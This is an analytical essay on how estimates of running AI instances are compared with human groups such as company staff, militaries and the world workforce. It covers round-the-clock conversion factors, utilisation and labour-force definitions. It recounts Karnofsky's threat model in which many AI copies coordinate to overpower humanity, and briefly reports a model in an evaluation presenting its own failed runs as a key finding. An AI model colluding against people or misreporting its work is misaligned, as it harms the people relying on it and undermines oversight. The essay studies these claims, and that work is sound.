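# Choosing the Human Comparison Class for AI Worker Counts

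## What it means to compare AI instances with people

An AI worker count is an estimate of how many copies of an AI model a given supply of computer chips could run at the same time, each on its own task. Published counts range from a few million into the billions. Few people can picture a billion copies of a program, so forecasters compare the count with the size of a human group, such as a company's staff, a country's workforce or an army. The group they choose changes how large the count seems. It also changes what they are claiming, because these groups do different kinds of work.

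Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, used three such groups in one sentence of his 2022 Cold Takes essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. He argued that AI systems no more capable than people could still overpower humanity if there were enough of them and they worked together, so he needed an estimate of how many copies there would be.

### Karnofsky's arithmetic

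Karnofsky took his inputs from the "biological anchors" report, in which Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI system and how much it would take to run one. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on a computer. He supposed that the first AI able to do anything a person can do while working remotely from a computer would arrive around 2036, that training it would take about 10³⁰ FLOP, and that running one copy would take about 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. Then he asked how much running time the training computation would buy if its owner spent it on copies:

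10³⁰ FLOP ÷ 10¹⁴ FLOP per second = 10¹⁶ seconds

A year has about 31.6 million seconds, so this comes to roughly 317 million years. Karnofsky rounds it to 300 million and writes that the developer could run "several hundred million copies for about a year each".

The number of copies depends on the words "for about a year each", because the division yields a total running time, which becomes a number of copies only once somebody picks a duration. The same total running time would cover 32 million copies for ten years, or 3.8 billion copies for a month. A year is a sensible choice, since people also count their own labour by the year.

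The inputs are also uncertain. Karnofsky assumes that running each copy takes a tenth of the compute in Cotra's central estimate. Using her central value and changing nothing else reduces the count to about 32 million. His figure for training compute is about ten times what Cotra expected to be available in 2036, and is near the 30th percentile of the requirement estimated by one of her methods. He picked both numbers to fit an early arrival date, and he notes that Cotra's central assumptions taken together would give more copies, but at a later date.

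A reader of Cold Takes' cross-post on the Effective Altruism Forum asked what happens if training has used the whole budget. The answer in the comments was that the claim requires about twice the training resources, half to train the model and half to run it. A developer who could raise the training budget for a speculative project could probably raise the same amount again once the project had worked. That seems right, but the count then describes how many instances a developer could soon afford to run, rather than how many could run on the machines left idle when training ends.

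Here is how the three comparisons come out at 317 million copies.

| Group of people | Karnofsky's claim | Check | What the ratio is about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff of Intel or Google | over 1,000 times as many copies | holds for any firm with fewer than about 317,000 employees | how much labour one company could command |
| US active and reserve forces | over 100 times as many copies | holds for any force smaller than about 3.17 million | size relative to a military |
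| World working-age population | copies equal to 5–10% of it | 6.3% of 5 billion | share of humanity |

Karnofsky gives a headcount only for the last group. He calculates it as 65% of 7.9 billion people, which he rounds to 5 billion. His range of 5 to 10% corresponds to 250 to 500 million copies, so the result of the division falls within his range, towards the low end.

The company comparison is about corporate capacity. A developer that had been one technology firm among several would have a labour force on a scale no firm has ever had. The ratio depends heavily on the firm chosen. *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*, an October 2025 estimate by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, gives the world's largest employer 2.1 million staff. The copies are about 150 times as numerous as that employer's staff, instead of 1,000 times.

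Comparing AI instances with the armed forces makes military size the subject. It is also a worse match, because Karnofsky's copies have no bodies and only part of a soldier's job can be done from a desk.

Comparing the copies with the working-age population gives the smallest of the three figures, 6%, but this comparison is the closest to Karnofsky's actual argument. In reply to the objection that rival AIs would check one another, he writes that what matters is "the total number and resources of AIs vs. humans". Working-age humans would outnumber the copies by about sixteen to one, so Karnofsky calls the figure a starting point and adds a second step, in which the copies earn money, rent more hardware and find ways to run more copies on the same chips, until there are billions. The essay's conclusion about population depends on that second step, and critics have also contested the move from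 population to power.

None of Karnofsky's three ratios adjusts for hours worked. A copy that runs for a year runs for 8,760 hours, while a full-time employee works about 2,000. Reservists serve part-time, and the working-age population includes students, carers and people without jobs. As comparisons of labour, all three ratios are therefore too low, by a factor of a little over four if everyone in the human group works full-time and by more if some do not.

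The essay is a good source for this way of comparing but not for the number, because Karnofsky was reasoning about a hypothetical system fourteen years away. Newer estimates start from real models and chip production. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) worked from projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the component that limits how many AI chips manufacturers can make. They found that two years of chip production could support tens to hundreds of millions of agents running today's most capable models, or billions running cheaper ones.

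### Terms

Writers in this area use "copies", "agents", "AIs" and "digital workers" more or less interchangeably, though the words do not always mean the same thing. This section uses five terms to keep the comparisons clear.

- *Comparison class*: the group of people that a writer sets an AI count beside, or divides it by. When Karnofsky writes "over 1000x" about Google, Google's employees are the comparison class.
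- *Instance*: one continuously running session of an AI model, working on its own task. If one session fixes a bug while another session of the same model drafts a letter, that makes two instances.
- *Concurrent count*: the number of instances running at the same moment. A company with 1,000 sessions open at noon has a concurrent count of 1,000 at noon, even if it opens 50,000 sessions over the whole day.
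- *Headcount*: a number of people, whatever hours each of them works. A clinic with six full-time nurses and four half-time nurses has a headcount of ten.
- *Full-time equivalent*, or FTE: the amount of work one person does in a full-time working year, by convention about 2,000 hours. The same clinic has eight FTEs of nursing.

Karnofsky's copies are instances, and so are the agents that Li and Bye count, since they define an agent as one continuously running session. Epoch AI's "digital workers" are instead units of output, each equal to the tasks a human finishes in a working day.

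### Bodies, hours and output

Counts of AI workers are confusing mainly because they can measure headcount (how many instances are running), hours (how long they run in total) or output (how much gets done). The same machines produce a different number on each measure.

Li and Bye's figures show how much a worker count can depend on whether it counts agents or working hours. If the projected chips ran DeepSeek V4 Pro, one of the cheaper models, they would support about 1.9 billion concurrent agents. Running nonstop, those agents would work as many hours as about 8 billion full-time workers. A headline could use either number, and the larger is close to the world's population. Li and Bye say that the comparison covers only hours. They add that agents can work much faster than people and that the quality of the work varies, so neither number is an estimate of output.

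Speed also complicates the comparison, because an instance may do more work in an hour than a person does. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews in which five researchers at leading AI companies considered a scenario where 30 digital copies replace each employee, with the same skills but thinking 30 times as fast. The company would then have 30 times as many workers and 900 times as much cognitive labour. The researchers thought that compute for experiments would probably become the bottleneck, because finding better algorithms often means running large and expensive tests, and faster thinkers still have to wait for the tests to finish. The gain in research could therefore fall far short of 900-fold, though the scenario alone is not enough to determine by how much.

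Some real measurements now exist, and they show the same spread. OpenAI has reported that its researchers' agents put in 3.1 agent-workdays for each human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that this means 24.8 hours of running time, added up across agents and sub-agents that may be working at the same time. Those hours could come from about three instances running at any moment during an eight-hour day, or from barely more than one running around the clock. eWeek also points out that the metric does not establish that the researchers became 3.1 times as productive. The human side of the ratio is somewhat imprecise too, because OpenAI's "researchers" include people in research support roles, according to the newsletter The Rundown AI.

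Ramez Naam, a futurist who doubts that large swarms of agents will bring runaway progress, reports in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026) that token use per researcher at OpenAI rose 124-fold, while the number of experiments per researcher rose only 1.6-fold. (A token is a fragment of text, often a short word, that models read and write.) Token use measures machine activity, and treating it as a measure of research would overstate growth by a factor of nearly 80 if research grew in line with experiments. The number of experiments is also an imperfect measure of research, because experiments can become better chosen without becoming more numerous, and the supply of chips limits how many a lab can run, however many agents are planning them. But it is much closer than token use to what a lab wants from its staff.

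Another way is to count output from the start, as Epoch AI tried to do in its 2025 estimate for OpenAI. Epoch AI took tasks whose human completion time is known, such as debugging a program that takes a human coder an hour, and looked at how many tokens GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model, needed for the same tasks. On tasks from the evaluation group METR, GPT-5 typically needed 100,000 to 1 million tokens per human hour, or 800,000 to 8 million per eight-hour day. Dividing a daily supply of 19 trillion tokens by those figures gives 2.4 million to 24 million digital workers. Epoch AI combined this with a second approach and reached a median of 7 million, with very wide uncertainty.

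An advantage of this measure over counting sessions is that it doesn't depend on speed, idle time or the number of instances, because the unit is a finished piece of work. But a digital worker in this sense equals one person's day only on the kind of task used to define the unit. Epoch AI compares the 7 million digital workers with the 2.1 million staff of the world's largest employer, though presumably few of those staff spend their days on tasks like debugging programs.

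Karnofsky's count is also about output, although it reads like a count of individuals. In a footnote, he allows that a developer might run fewer copies of a bigger model or more copies of a smaller one, but either way the total productivity should be at least that of several hundred million human-like copies. The essay's "population" is therefore partly a measure of capability, and any uncertainty about how much one copy can do also applies to it.

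### One instance for one person

Every comparison of this kind assumes that one instance does roughly what one person in the comparison class does. Writers often leave this assumption unstated, but *Counting AGIs*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, states it, so readers can question whether it holds. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people across most kinds of thinking. The post describes a hypothetical hundred million AGIs, "each as productive as a typical American worker". That would be like adding about 74% to the US full-time workforce, which had 135 million workers in 2024.

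An AI instance has to stand in for a Google employee when compared with Google's staff, a soldier when compared with the armed forces, and an average adult, who may be a farmer or a nurse, when compared with the working-age population. Karnofsky stipulates an AI that does remote computer work, perhaps with the skills of unusually well-paid people such as scientists, software engineers and quantitative traders. Such an AI is a fair match for many Google employees, but it would be better than the average adult at desk work and unable to do manual work.

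Current models meet the condition for only some tasks. The most direct evidence comes from Epoch AI, which tested models on its own employees' jobs and graded them by the standard it applies to staff. The October 2026 round covered six models and 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The two highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

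Counting that as 0.65 of a worker would be a mistake, because Epoch would have rejected or sent back any of those pieces of work if a human had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on response length so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. A person has to spend time catching errors like that. In November, Hong (2026) repeated the exercise with newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none of the six met the employee standard.

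Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. For that task, counting one instance as one person is about right. Ethan Mollick, who writes about using AI at work, sees the same unevenness across a broader range of tasks. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), he judges the newest Claude model to be almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that can be done on a computer, though it still falls well behind in parts of many tasks. He adds that most jobs involve a good deal besides using a computer.

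The assumption can also underestimate AI instances. OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, came from a swarm of about 10,000 agents. Ten thousand typical office workers would not have solved it however many years they worked, so calling the swarm "10,000 workers" greatly understates its capacity, at least for that job. On OpenAI's more ordinary research work, the assumption overestimates the agents. According to The Rundown AI, more than half of their successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed a human to step in. This human help offsets some of the labour the instances add, but a count of instances does not subtract it.

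## Converting round-the-clock operation into human working years

Employees go home at the end of the day, and an AI instance can keep running. Anyone who sets instances beside workers has to decide what to do about the extra hours. The usual answer is to convert the instances into full-time equivalents:

FTEs = instances × 8,760 × utilisation × serial speed ÷ working year

A 365-day year has 8,760 hours. *Utilisation* is the share of its running time that an instance spends doing useful work rather than waiting. *Serial speed* is how fast one instance completes a task compared with one person, so an instance that takes half an hour to do a person's hour-long job has a serial speed of 2. The *working year* is again about 2,000 hours.

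Suppose that 1,000 instances never wait and work as fast as people. Over a year they work 8.76 million hours. Dividing by a 2,000-hour working year gives 4,380 FTEs, so each instance supplies the hours of 4.38 full-time workers. That number, 8,760 divided by the working year, is the *round-the-clock factor*. Some writers calculate by the week instead, dividing 168 hours by 40, and get 4.2. Their figure is slightly lower because it assumes that people work all 52 weeks, while a 2,000-hour year is fifty 40-hour weeks, which leaves two weeks for holidays.

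Setting utilisation and speed to 1 simplifies the arithmetic, but both values are assumptions, and changing the speed alone can change the result substantially. Epoch AI's range for an hour of human programming is 100,000 to 1 million GPT-5 tokens. At an illustrative rate of 50 tokens a second, an instance would finish that hour's work in 33 minutes at the low end of the range and in five and a half hours at the high end, so its serial speed would be between 1.8 and 0.18 times a human's. Running all year without a pause, it would do the work of 7.9 people at the first speed and 0.8 people at the second. The job also includes steps other than producing tokens, such as running software tests, which take the same time whether a person or an AI starts them.

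### How long people work

American payroll offices often use a year of 2,080 hours (40 hours times 52 weeks, with no holidays taken out), which gives a factor of 4.21. Actual working hours vary more than these conventions do. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, publishes the average hours worked per employed person, which include overtime and exclude holidays and sick leave. The country rows below use its 2022 figures, rounded to the nearest ten hours.

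| Human year | Hours | Workers matched by one nonstop instance |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 1,340 | 6.5 |
| United Kingdom | 1,530 | 5.7 |
| Japan | 1,610 | 5.4 |
| OECD average | 1,750 | 5.0 |
| United States | 1,810 | 4.8 |
| South Korea | 1,900 | 4.6 |
| Round-number convention | 2,000 | 4.38 |
| US payroll convention | 2,080 | 4.21 |
| Mexico | 2,230 | 3.9 |

Germany's figure is low in large part because part-time work is common there, so the 6.5 counts average German workers, not FTEs. The OECD also cautions that its national figures come from different kinds of sources and are better for following one country over time than for ranking countries, so the second digit is unreliable. The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labour, put the worldwide average before the pandemic at about 44 hours a week. Dividing the 168 hours in a week by 44 gives 3.8.

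The right row depends on which human number the AI count is compared with. The right divisor is the average German working year for a headcount of everyone employed in Germany, including part-timers, and a full-time year for a number of FTEs. Dividing by the German average of 1,340 hours and then comparing the result with a count of FTEs would overstate the AI side by about half. Soldiers on operations are on duty for much longer than 40 hours a week, which lowers their factor.

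Still, the whole table spans less than a factor of two. The other terms in the formula are much less certain than that.

### The estimate for chips made through 2027

Li and Bye's October 2026 estimate is the most recent large count that uses this conversion. They converted projected memory shipments from 2025 through 2027 into an equivalent number of GB300s, a recent Nvidia AI chip, and multiplied by the number of agents each chip can run at once. If the agents built on today's most capable models ran nonstop, they would work as many hours a week as roughly 140 to 700 million full-time workers.

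The weekly version of the factor is 4.2. Dividing the range of 140 million to 700 million full-time workers by 4.2 gives roughly 33 million to 170 million agents running at the same moment. The same factor converts the 1.9 billion cheaper agents to 8 billion full-time workers. Using 4.38 instead would raise the first range to about 146 million to 730 million, a small change when the top of the range is already five times the bottom. The choice of model matters much more, because the same chips would run at least eleven times as many of the cheaper agents.

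Li and Bye estimate what the hardware could support. They point out that data centre construction may delay the date when the chips come online. Their count also assumes that every chip runs agents, whereas AI companies use many of their chips to train models and run experiments. Epoch AI's 2025 estimate was that around 44% of OpenAI's computing power went into running finished models. If the same split held for the new chips, the agents would work as many hours as roughly 60 million to 310 million full-time employees. This correction applies to the first term of the formula, the number of instances, and is separate from any correction for how busy those instances are.

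### Counts that already include the night

Some AI worker counts already include the night hours, so applying the factor of 4.38 to them would count those hours twice. Epoch AI's estimate of 7 million digital workers is the clearest example.

Epoch divided OpenAI's daily token output by a person's. It estimated the person's output from the programming tasks already described and, separately, from the speed of human thought, around 380 words a minute. At that speed, a person produces about 182,000 words, or some 240,000 tokens, in eight hours. Dividing OpenAI's 19 trillion daily tokens by 240,000 gives about 80 million workers. Epoch's median of 7 million blends the two methods, partly because nobody knows how many "human tokens" one GPT-5 token is worth.

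Both methods use the same time units. The 19 trillion tokens are the output of a full 24-hour day, while the human day is eight hours long. The 7 million figure therefore already counts all three shifts of a machine that runs through the night, and multiplying it by 4.38 would count them again.

The daily sum leaves out days off. Machines produce tokens 365 days a year, while someone who works 2,000 hours in eight-hour days works 250 days, a ratio of 1.46. With a 2,080-hour year, the ratio is 1.40, the same as seven days over five. The full round-the-clock factor is 4.38, which is 3 for the eight-hour shifts in a day times 1.46 for weekends and holidays. Epoch's number already includes the shifts, so only the 1.46 is missing. Measured over a year, 7 million digital workers come to about 10 million FTEs. Multiplying by 4.38 instead would count the shifts twice and give 31 million.

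Whether to apply even the 1.46 multiplier depends on the comparison. Without it, 7 million is the right figure to compare with the number of people at work on an ordinary weekday, but 10 million is better for comparison with a company's annual labour.

Discounting this estimate for idle machines would be a second mistake. Epoch AI estimated the daily token supply partly from hardware, assuming that chips achieve only 5% to 30% of their theoretical maximum when they run models. It also used usage figures of about 4 billion ChatGPT messages a day at 4,000 tokens each, with an allowance for software developers' traffic. An instance produces no tokens while it waits, so the total already excludes idle time.

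OpenAI's figure of 3.1 agent-workdays for each human workday uses the same convention, since those workdays are eight hours long. An estimate already accounts for round-the-clock operation if it divides everything the machines did in a calendar day or week by an eight-hour human day or a forty-hour human week.

### Agent hours at Anthropic

The factor of 4.38 rests on the assumption that a machine running round the clock is working the whole time. Anthropic, which makes Claude, has published the best data for checking this. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), a study of the company's own workforce, found that by August the hours of interactive AI agents outnumbered employees' hours 6 to 1. *The Agent Workforce Kit* (Dominguez, 2026), a newsletter guide to the study, puts the ratio in the research organisations at 19 to 1. The study drew on personnel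 records, logs of AI use, calendars, chat messages, hiring managers' scorecards and interviews with 17 employees.

A detailed Korean summary by Park (2026), *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화*, describes how machine and human hours were counted. The machine count includes only interactive sessions that an employee launched personally. It adds up the hours of sub-agents, the helpers that a main agent starts, so five sub-agents working side by side for an hour count as five hours. It includes the time the model spends generating text and using tools, such as running a program, but excludes waits of more than 30 minutes. The human count is the number of employees multiplied by 40 hours a week.

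The 6-to-1 result compares hours worked, so it doesn't require six agents for every employee. Six times 40 hours is 240 agent-hours a week, and a week has 168 hours, so an average of about 1.4 agents per employee running around the clock would produce the ratio. In research, it would take an average of about 4.5 agents per employee. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, gives Anthropic's staff as more than 3,500 people. At 6 to 1, agents for 3,500 people would work the hours of 21,000 full-time employees, which takes an average of 5,000 instances running at any time. Multiplying the 6 by 4.2 would repeat the double-counting error, since the 40-hour week is already in the denominator.

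The 40-hour week is also an assumption. In *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, the software engineer Hochstein (2026) calls it naive, which is probably right for a company growing this fast. If staff worked 55 hours a week, the ratio would fall from 6 to about 4.4.

Some press accounts conflate two different measurements. Agent hours first passed human hours in March 2026, but Dominguez explains that the March count includes every session, even those that agents run autonomously. The August ratio covers only sessions that individual employees direct. Comparing the two figures therefore doesn't give a growth rate, and the August ratio for all of Anthropic's agents must be higher than 6.

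### How much of the time is waiting

According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, the same study found that agents in interactive sessions spent 80% of the elapsed time waiting for a person's input. Wilmers and colleagues conclude that human attention has become the bottleneck for agent output.

Hochstein gives estimates, by department, of the time staff would need to read everything their agents write, assuming 0.75 words per token and a reading speed of 250 words a minute. Marketing and communications staff would need 12 hours a week, and finance and accounting staff would need 43. Engineering and research staff would need 424 hours, more than the 168 hours in a week. Engineers don't read it all, but the agents keep stopping to ask them questions, which pile up.

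A made-up example shows how this produces low utilisation. If an engineer needs two minutes to answer an agent's question, and each answer gives the agent enough direction for six minutes of work, the engineer can give 30 answers an hour, enough for 180 minutes of agent work. Each agent spends two minutes waiting for an answer and six working, so four agents would take up all of the engineer's attention. An engineer who opens fifteen sessions still gets 180 minutes of work an hour, with each agent busy 20% of the time. In this situation, the number of open sessions is a poor measure of how much labour the agents supply, and low utilisation doesn't mean that they are bad at their work.

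The 6 to 1 ratio excludes long waits but may include short ones. Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026) describes the measure as the agents' runtime, excluding any wait longer than 30 minutes, and Park gives the same cut-off. This could mean that the clock runs only while an agent is generating text or using a tool, and that the 30-minute rule removes tools that have stalled. In that case, all six hours are working hours. It could also mean that the clock keeps running through every pause shorter than 30 minutes, such as when a person takes ten minutes to answer. The second reading seems somewhat more likely, because a 30-minute rule would exclude little if the clock already stopped at each pause.

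The agents that employees directed worked between 1.2 and six hours for each hour the employees worked. The ratio is six if none of the six hours was waiting, and 1.2 if the 80% applies in full to the hours in the count. The true value should be above 1.2, because some of the waiting must have been overnight or during long meetings, and the 30-minute rule removes those gaps.

### What 20% does to the factor

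With utilisation at 20%, the round-the-clock factor nearly disappears:

4.38 × 0.2 = 0.88

An instance that is available all year and works a fifth of the time works 1,752 hours, a little less than a full-time employee and almost exactly the OECD average per worker. It must work 23% of the time to match a full-time employee, and below that, a raw count of instances overstates the number of FTEs.

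The 20% figure is close to the human share of the week (40 of 168 hours, or 24%), which may not be a coincidence. A session left open from one Monday to the next and kept busy during all office hours would still spend 76% of its time waiting. Part of the 80% could therefore be nights and weekends, in which case the agents were busier during the working day than the figure suggests. It would also be wrong to discount once for waiting and again for people going home, unless the waiting figure covers office hours only.

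If the hours of Li and Bye's agents were multiplied by 20%, they would fall from the equivalent of 140 to 700 million full-time employees to the equivalent of 28 to 140 million, which is fewer employees than there are agents. There are two good arguments for keeping the larger estimate.

Interactive sessions are the worst case for waiting because they involve a person by design, and the whole 80% is time spent waiting for that person. Agents that run autonomously spend less time waiting for people. Dominguez writes that fleets of agents at Anthropic fill in tests, maintain infrastructure code and translate whole codebases.

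Data on usage outside the company show a similar pattern. In Anthropic's June 2026 data on how customers use Claude, the median conversation for writing a blog post or an article in the chat product or Cowork takes 13 rounds of back-and-forth. In Claude Code, the company's tool for delegating longer tasks, the median session that produces a blog post contains a single human prompt, so Claude doesn't have to wait for a person after it starts, at least until the result is ready. The longest-running Claude Code sessions also grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, according to Pinkston (2026), in *Anthropic Study Reveals AI Agents Run 45 Minutes Autonomously as Trust Builds*.

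These figures support a utilisation value above 20% for autonomous agents, but none of them measures it. The value would still be below 100%, because agents wait for tests, for one another and for time on the chips that run experiments. Long tasks also still need human intervention, as OpenAI's researchers found.

The other reply is that people are idle too. An FTE is a year of paid hours, which include breaks, slow afternoons, unnecessary meetings and waiting for colleagues to reply. Anthropic's 40 hours per employee are also paid hours, since the researchers multiplied a headcount and did not time anyone. Discounting idle time only for the AI instance therefore understates how many employees it equals. A fair formula would divide the instance's utilisation by the person's. If people did useful work in 70% of their paid hours, again an illustrative figure, an instance at 20% utilisation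 would equal 0.88 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.25 full-time employees.

This reply is right, but it offsets only a little of the reduction from waiting. The figure would return to 4.38 only if people were also idle 80% of the time.

Coordination time complicates the count for both humans and AI agents. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the share of interactive sessions Anthropic's employees devote to managing other agents rose from 10% to 22%, and an agent checking another agent's work adds hours like any other agent. Human companies count managers and reviewers as FTEs, so these hours probably belong in the total, but they are a reason not to expect output to rise in proportion to hours.

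It didn't do so at Anthropic, as far as the figures allow a comparison. Dominguez reports that in the months after December 2025, code contributions per engineer rose to 5.1 times their earlier level, contracts per legal employee to 3.1 times and deals per salesperson to 1.7 times. Employees already had some agents in the earlier period, and the company's sales were booming for other reasons, so dividing these figures by 6 wouldn't give a serial speed. Hochstein raises a more basic doubt, that the study never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. If agents are cheap and employees' attention is scarce, a company might sensibly leave most of its agents idle.

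### Waiting sessions and busy chips

Whether the 20% should reduce a count depends on whether the count is of open sessions or running hardware. An agent waiting for an answer still has an open session but may be using almost none of the chip it runs on.

One chip serves many sessions by switching among them quickly. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports that Nvidia's GB300 sustained 57.5 concurrent agents per chip in a benchmark, compared with 1.4 for the older H200. The benchmark counts active agents. When one stops to wait for a person, the chip can work on the others or on a queued session. If every session were active only 20% of the time, the same chip could in principle keep nearly 290 open, with about 57 active at any moment, while doing the same amount of work as before.

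The 20% applies in full to a count that starts from open sessions, so a company that reports 10,000 open agent sessions has roughly 2,000 agents working. It mostly does not apply to a count that starts from chips, as Li and Bye's does, because their agents are slots on the hardware, and another session can use a slot that one leaves empty.

Memory limits this sharing. A session's working memory, a record of the text so far in a form the model can use, normally sits in the high-bandwidth memory attached to the chip. Leaving it there while the agent waits ties up the same component whose supply limits Li and Bye's count. To free that memory, the operator can move the record to cheaper storage, or delete it and have the model process the text again when the person replies. Either option takes extra time or computation, so it may not be worthwhile for a pause of a few seconds, but it almost certainly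 is for an overnight wait. The hardware is therefore easiest to give to somebody else during long waits, which presumably account for much of the 80%.

If everyone stops work at the same hour, no other sessions are queued to fill the empty slots. In Anthropic's June data, use of Claude follows the human week closely. Personal conversations make up about 35% of chat and Cowork use on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends. Business correspondence peaks slightly between 10 and 11 in the morning, and requests for recipes are 2.3 times as frequent at six in the evening as on average. At weekends, Claude Code use shifts from backend architecture, debugging and data storage towards agent design, quantitative trading and games.

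These figures are all shares of conversations, not volumes, so we can't tell from them how far total traffic drops at night or on a Sunday. If the total stayed level through the weekend, the change in shares would mean about a fifth fewer conversations for work and study. The total probably falls too, which would make the drop larger. However, a company with customers worldwide sells to Asian offices while American ones are closed, which evens out the load. Tasks from better-paid occupations also gain share on nights and weekends, so some professional work continues during the quiet hours.

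In a separate study of about 400,000 interactive sessions, Anthropic found that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, or 12% of the week. An agent that worked only in those hours, with one session per user, would supply half an FTE. Most of the other 148 hours can be used for work only if the user gives the agent tasks that run unattended, or if the provider rents the chips to someone else.

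Li and Bye's agents will therefore work around the clock only if customers pay for enough work to fill the chips. Their revenue figures allow a rough estimate of the shortfall. If only 20% of the total computing power served paying customers, at current prices, their main estimate would imply $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion in annual revenue. The leading developers would reach about $1 trillion by the end of 2027 if their revenue kept growing fivefold a year. At those prices, $1 trillion would pay for between a fifth and two-fifths of that capacity, and a nonstop factor of 4.2 would shrink to between 0.8 and 1.6. Falling prices would raise the factor again, because the same revenue would buy more agent hours. Li and Bye leave open whether demand will grow fast enough to prevent the new chips from producing a glut of agents.

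## Comparison with the total workforce and with whole populations

Li and Bye's cheaper agents would supply the hours of 8 billion full-time workers, about one for every person alive. Since most people don't have a job, that would be about twice the paid hours that people actually work.

A writer who compares AI instances with "humanity" may mean everyone alive, everyone of working age, everyone in the labour force or everyone with a job. There are 2.3 times as many people alive as people with jobs.

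### Who counts as a worker

The world population includes babies and the very old. Statistics Times' *World population* (2026) gives the United Nations projection for 1 July 2026 as 8.30 billion. The US Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) gives 8.2 billion for the same month, but the difference is too small to matter here.

*Working-age population* has no agreed definition. The ILO usually counts everyone aged 15 and over, according to Our World in Data's *Work and Employment*, so a retired 80-year-old is included. *The Global Jobs Challenge* (Chrimes, Kose and colleagues, 2026), a World Bank study, uses an upper limit of 64.

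The *labour force* consists of people of working age who have a job or are looking for one. To count as unemployed, a person must have looked for work in the past four weeks and be able to start within about two weeks. Retired people, stay-at-home parents, and people who want a job but have given up looking are outside the labour force.

*Employed people* are those who did at least one hour of work for pay or profit in the week of the survey. Our World in Data gives the example of a man who cleans windscreens for tips at a traffic light in Bogotá. He counts as employed, as does a full-time software engineer. People who work without pay on a family farm also count.

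Lennon (2026), in *Global employment stable but decent jobs in short supply*, reports the ILO's projection that 186 million people worldwide, or 4.9% of the labour force, will be unemployed in 2026. This implies a labour force of about 3.8 billion, of whom about 3.6 billion have jobs. Gresser (2024), in *Trade Fact of the Week*, cites slightly lower ILO estimates for 2024, with a labour force of 3.70 billion and 3.51 billion people employed.

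The United Nations labour agency estimated that 57.9% of people aged 15 and over had jobs in 2024, so 3.6 billion workers imply about 6.2 billion people in that age group. A newer release of the series, in FRED's *Employment to Population Ratio for World* (2025), gives 58.1%, which barely changes the result. For ages 15 to 64, applying Karnofsky's 65% share to the current world population gives 5.4 billion people.

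| Group | People in 2026 | Karnofsky's 317 million copies as a share of the group |
|---|---|---|
| World population | 8.3 billion | 3.8% |
| Aged 15 and over | 6.2 billion | 5.1% |
| Aged 15 to 64 | 5.4 billion | 5.9% |
| Labour force | 3.8 billion | 8.3% |
| Employed people | 3.6 billion | 8.8% |

A writer can more than double the apparent size of an AI population by comparing it with the group in the bottom row instead of the top one. Employed people are the right group for claims about how much work gets done. Everyone aged 15 and over is a better group for claims about who could be called on in an emergency, since a retired engineer can come back to work. World population fits claims about the human species, such as whether AIs will ever outnumber us.

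Counting hours changes the ratio more than any choice of row. Under the one-hour rule, the 3.6 billion employed include many very part-time workers, but the ILO's pre-pandemic average was still 44 hours a week. All the employed together work about 159 billion hours a week, the equivalent of 4 billion full-time employees at 40 hours each. Karnofsky's 317 million copies equal 4% of the world's population in number, but running nonstop they would work 53 billion hours a week, a third of the human total.

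### What more labour does to output

The total workforce is the natural comparison class for claims about economic growth, because it is the whole supply of labour. Chrimes and colleagues list labour force growth among the main sources of growth in potential output, along with investment, education and skills, and total factor productivity (how efficiently an economy uses its workers and equipment).

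The ILO projected that employment would grow by 1.1% in 2026, or about 40 million people. According to the United Nations' *Decent work and economic growth*, output per worker grew by 1.7% in 2025, with similar rates projected through 2027. Together, these two rates imply economic growth of about 2.8% a year. If each of Karnofsky's copies equalled one average worker, 317 million of them would add about eight years of employment growth at once, at the 2026 pace.

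Output would rise by less than the number of workers, because new workers also need equipment, buildings and land. Economists often describe this with a production function such as

Y = A × K^0.4 × L^0.6

where Y is output, K is the stock of equipment and buildings, L is labour and A is total factor productivity. The exponents here are illustrative. If K and A stay the same, 8.8% more labour raises output by about 5%. Counting hours instead, the copies add a third to the labour supply and output rises by 19%. The first result is about two years of ordinary growth and the second a little over six. Both calculations treat an hour of a copy's time as equal to an hour of the average person's, including the average farmer's, which is the weakest part of the comparison.

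There are precedents for adding several hundred million workers, though none as fast. Chrimes and colleagues report that the working-age population of East Asia and the Pacific grew by 535 million between 1977 and 2002, while the region's economies were transformed. They project that Sub-Saharan Africa will add 625 million people of working age between 2025 and 2050, the largest increase any region has ever had, but are much less confident about what will follow. Incomes there are lower, government debt is higher and institutions are weaker than they were in most regions when their own booms began.

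Their estimate for the coming decade illustrates the risk of treating a population as a labour supply. About 1.2 billion young people in developing economies will reach working age by 2035. In an illustrative extrapolation, only a little over 400 million of them would have jobs that year, and about 300 million would be neither working nor studying. Most of the rest would still be in education. An AI instance, like a person who is able to work, adds to output only when it has work to do and the means to do it.

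### From numbers to power

Karnofsky's essay on Cold Takes uses population for a different purpose. In outline, the argument is:

1. AI systems can do the intellectual work of people.
2. Their number rivals humanity's, or soon will.
3. They act together against people.
4. Therefore they can out-produce humanity and overpower it.

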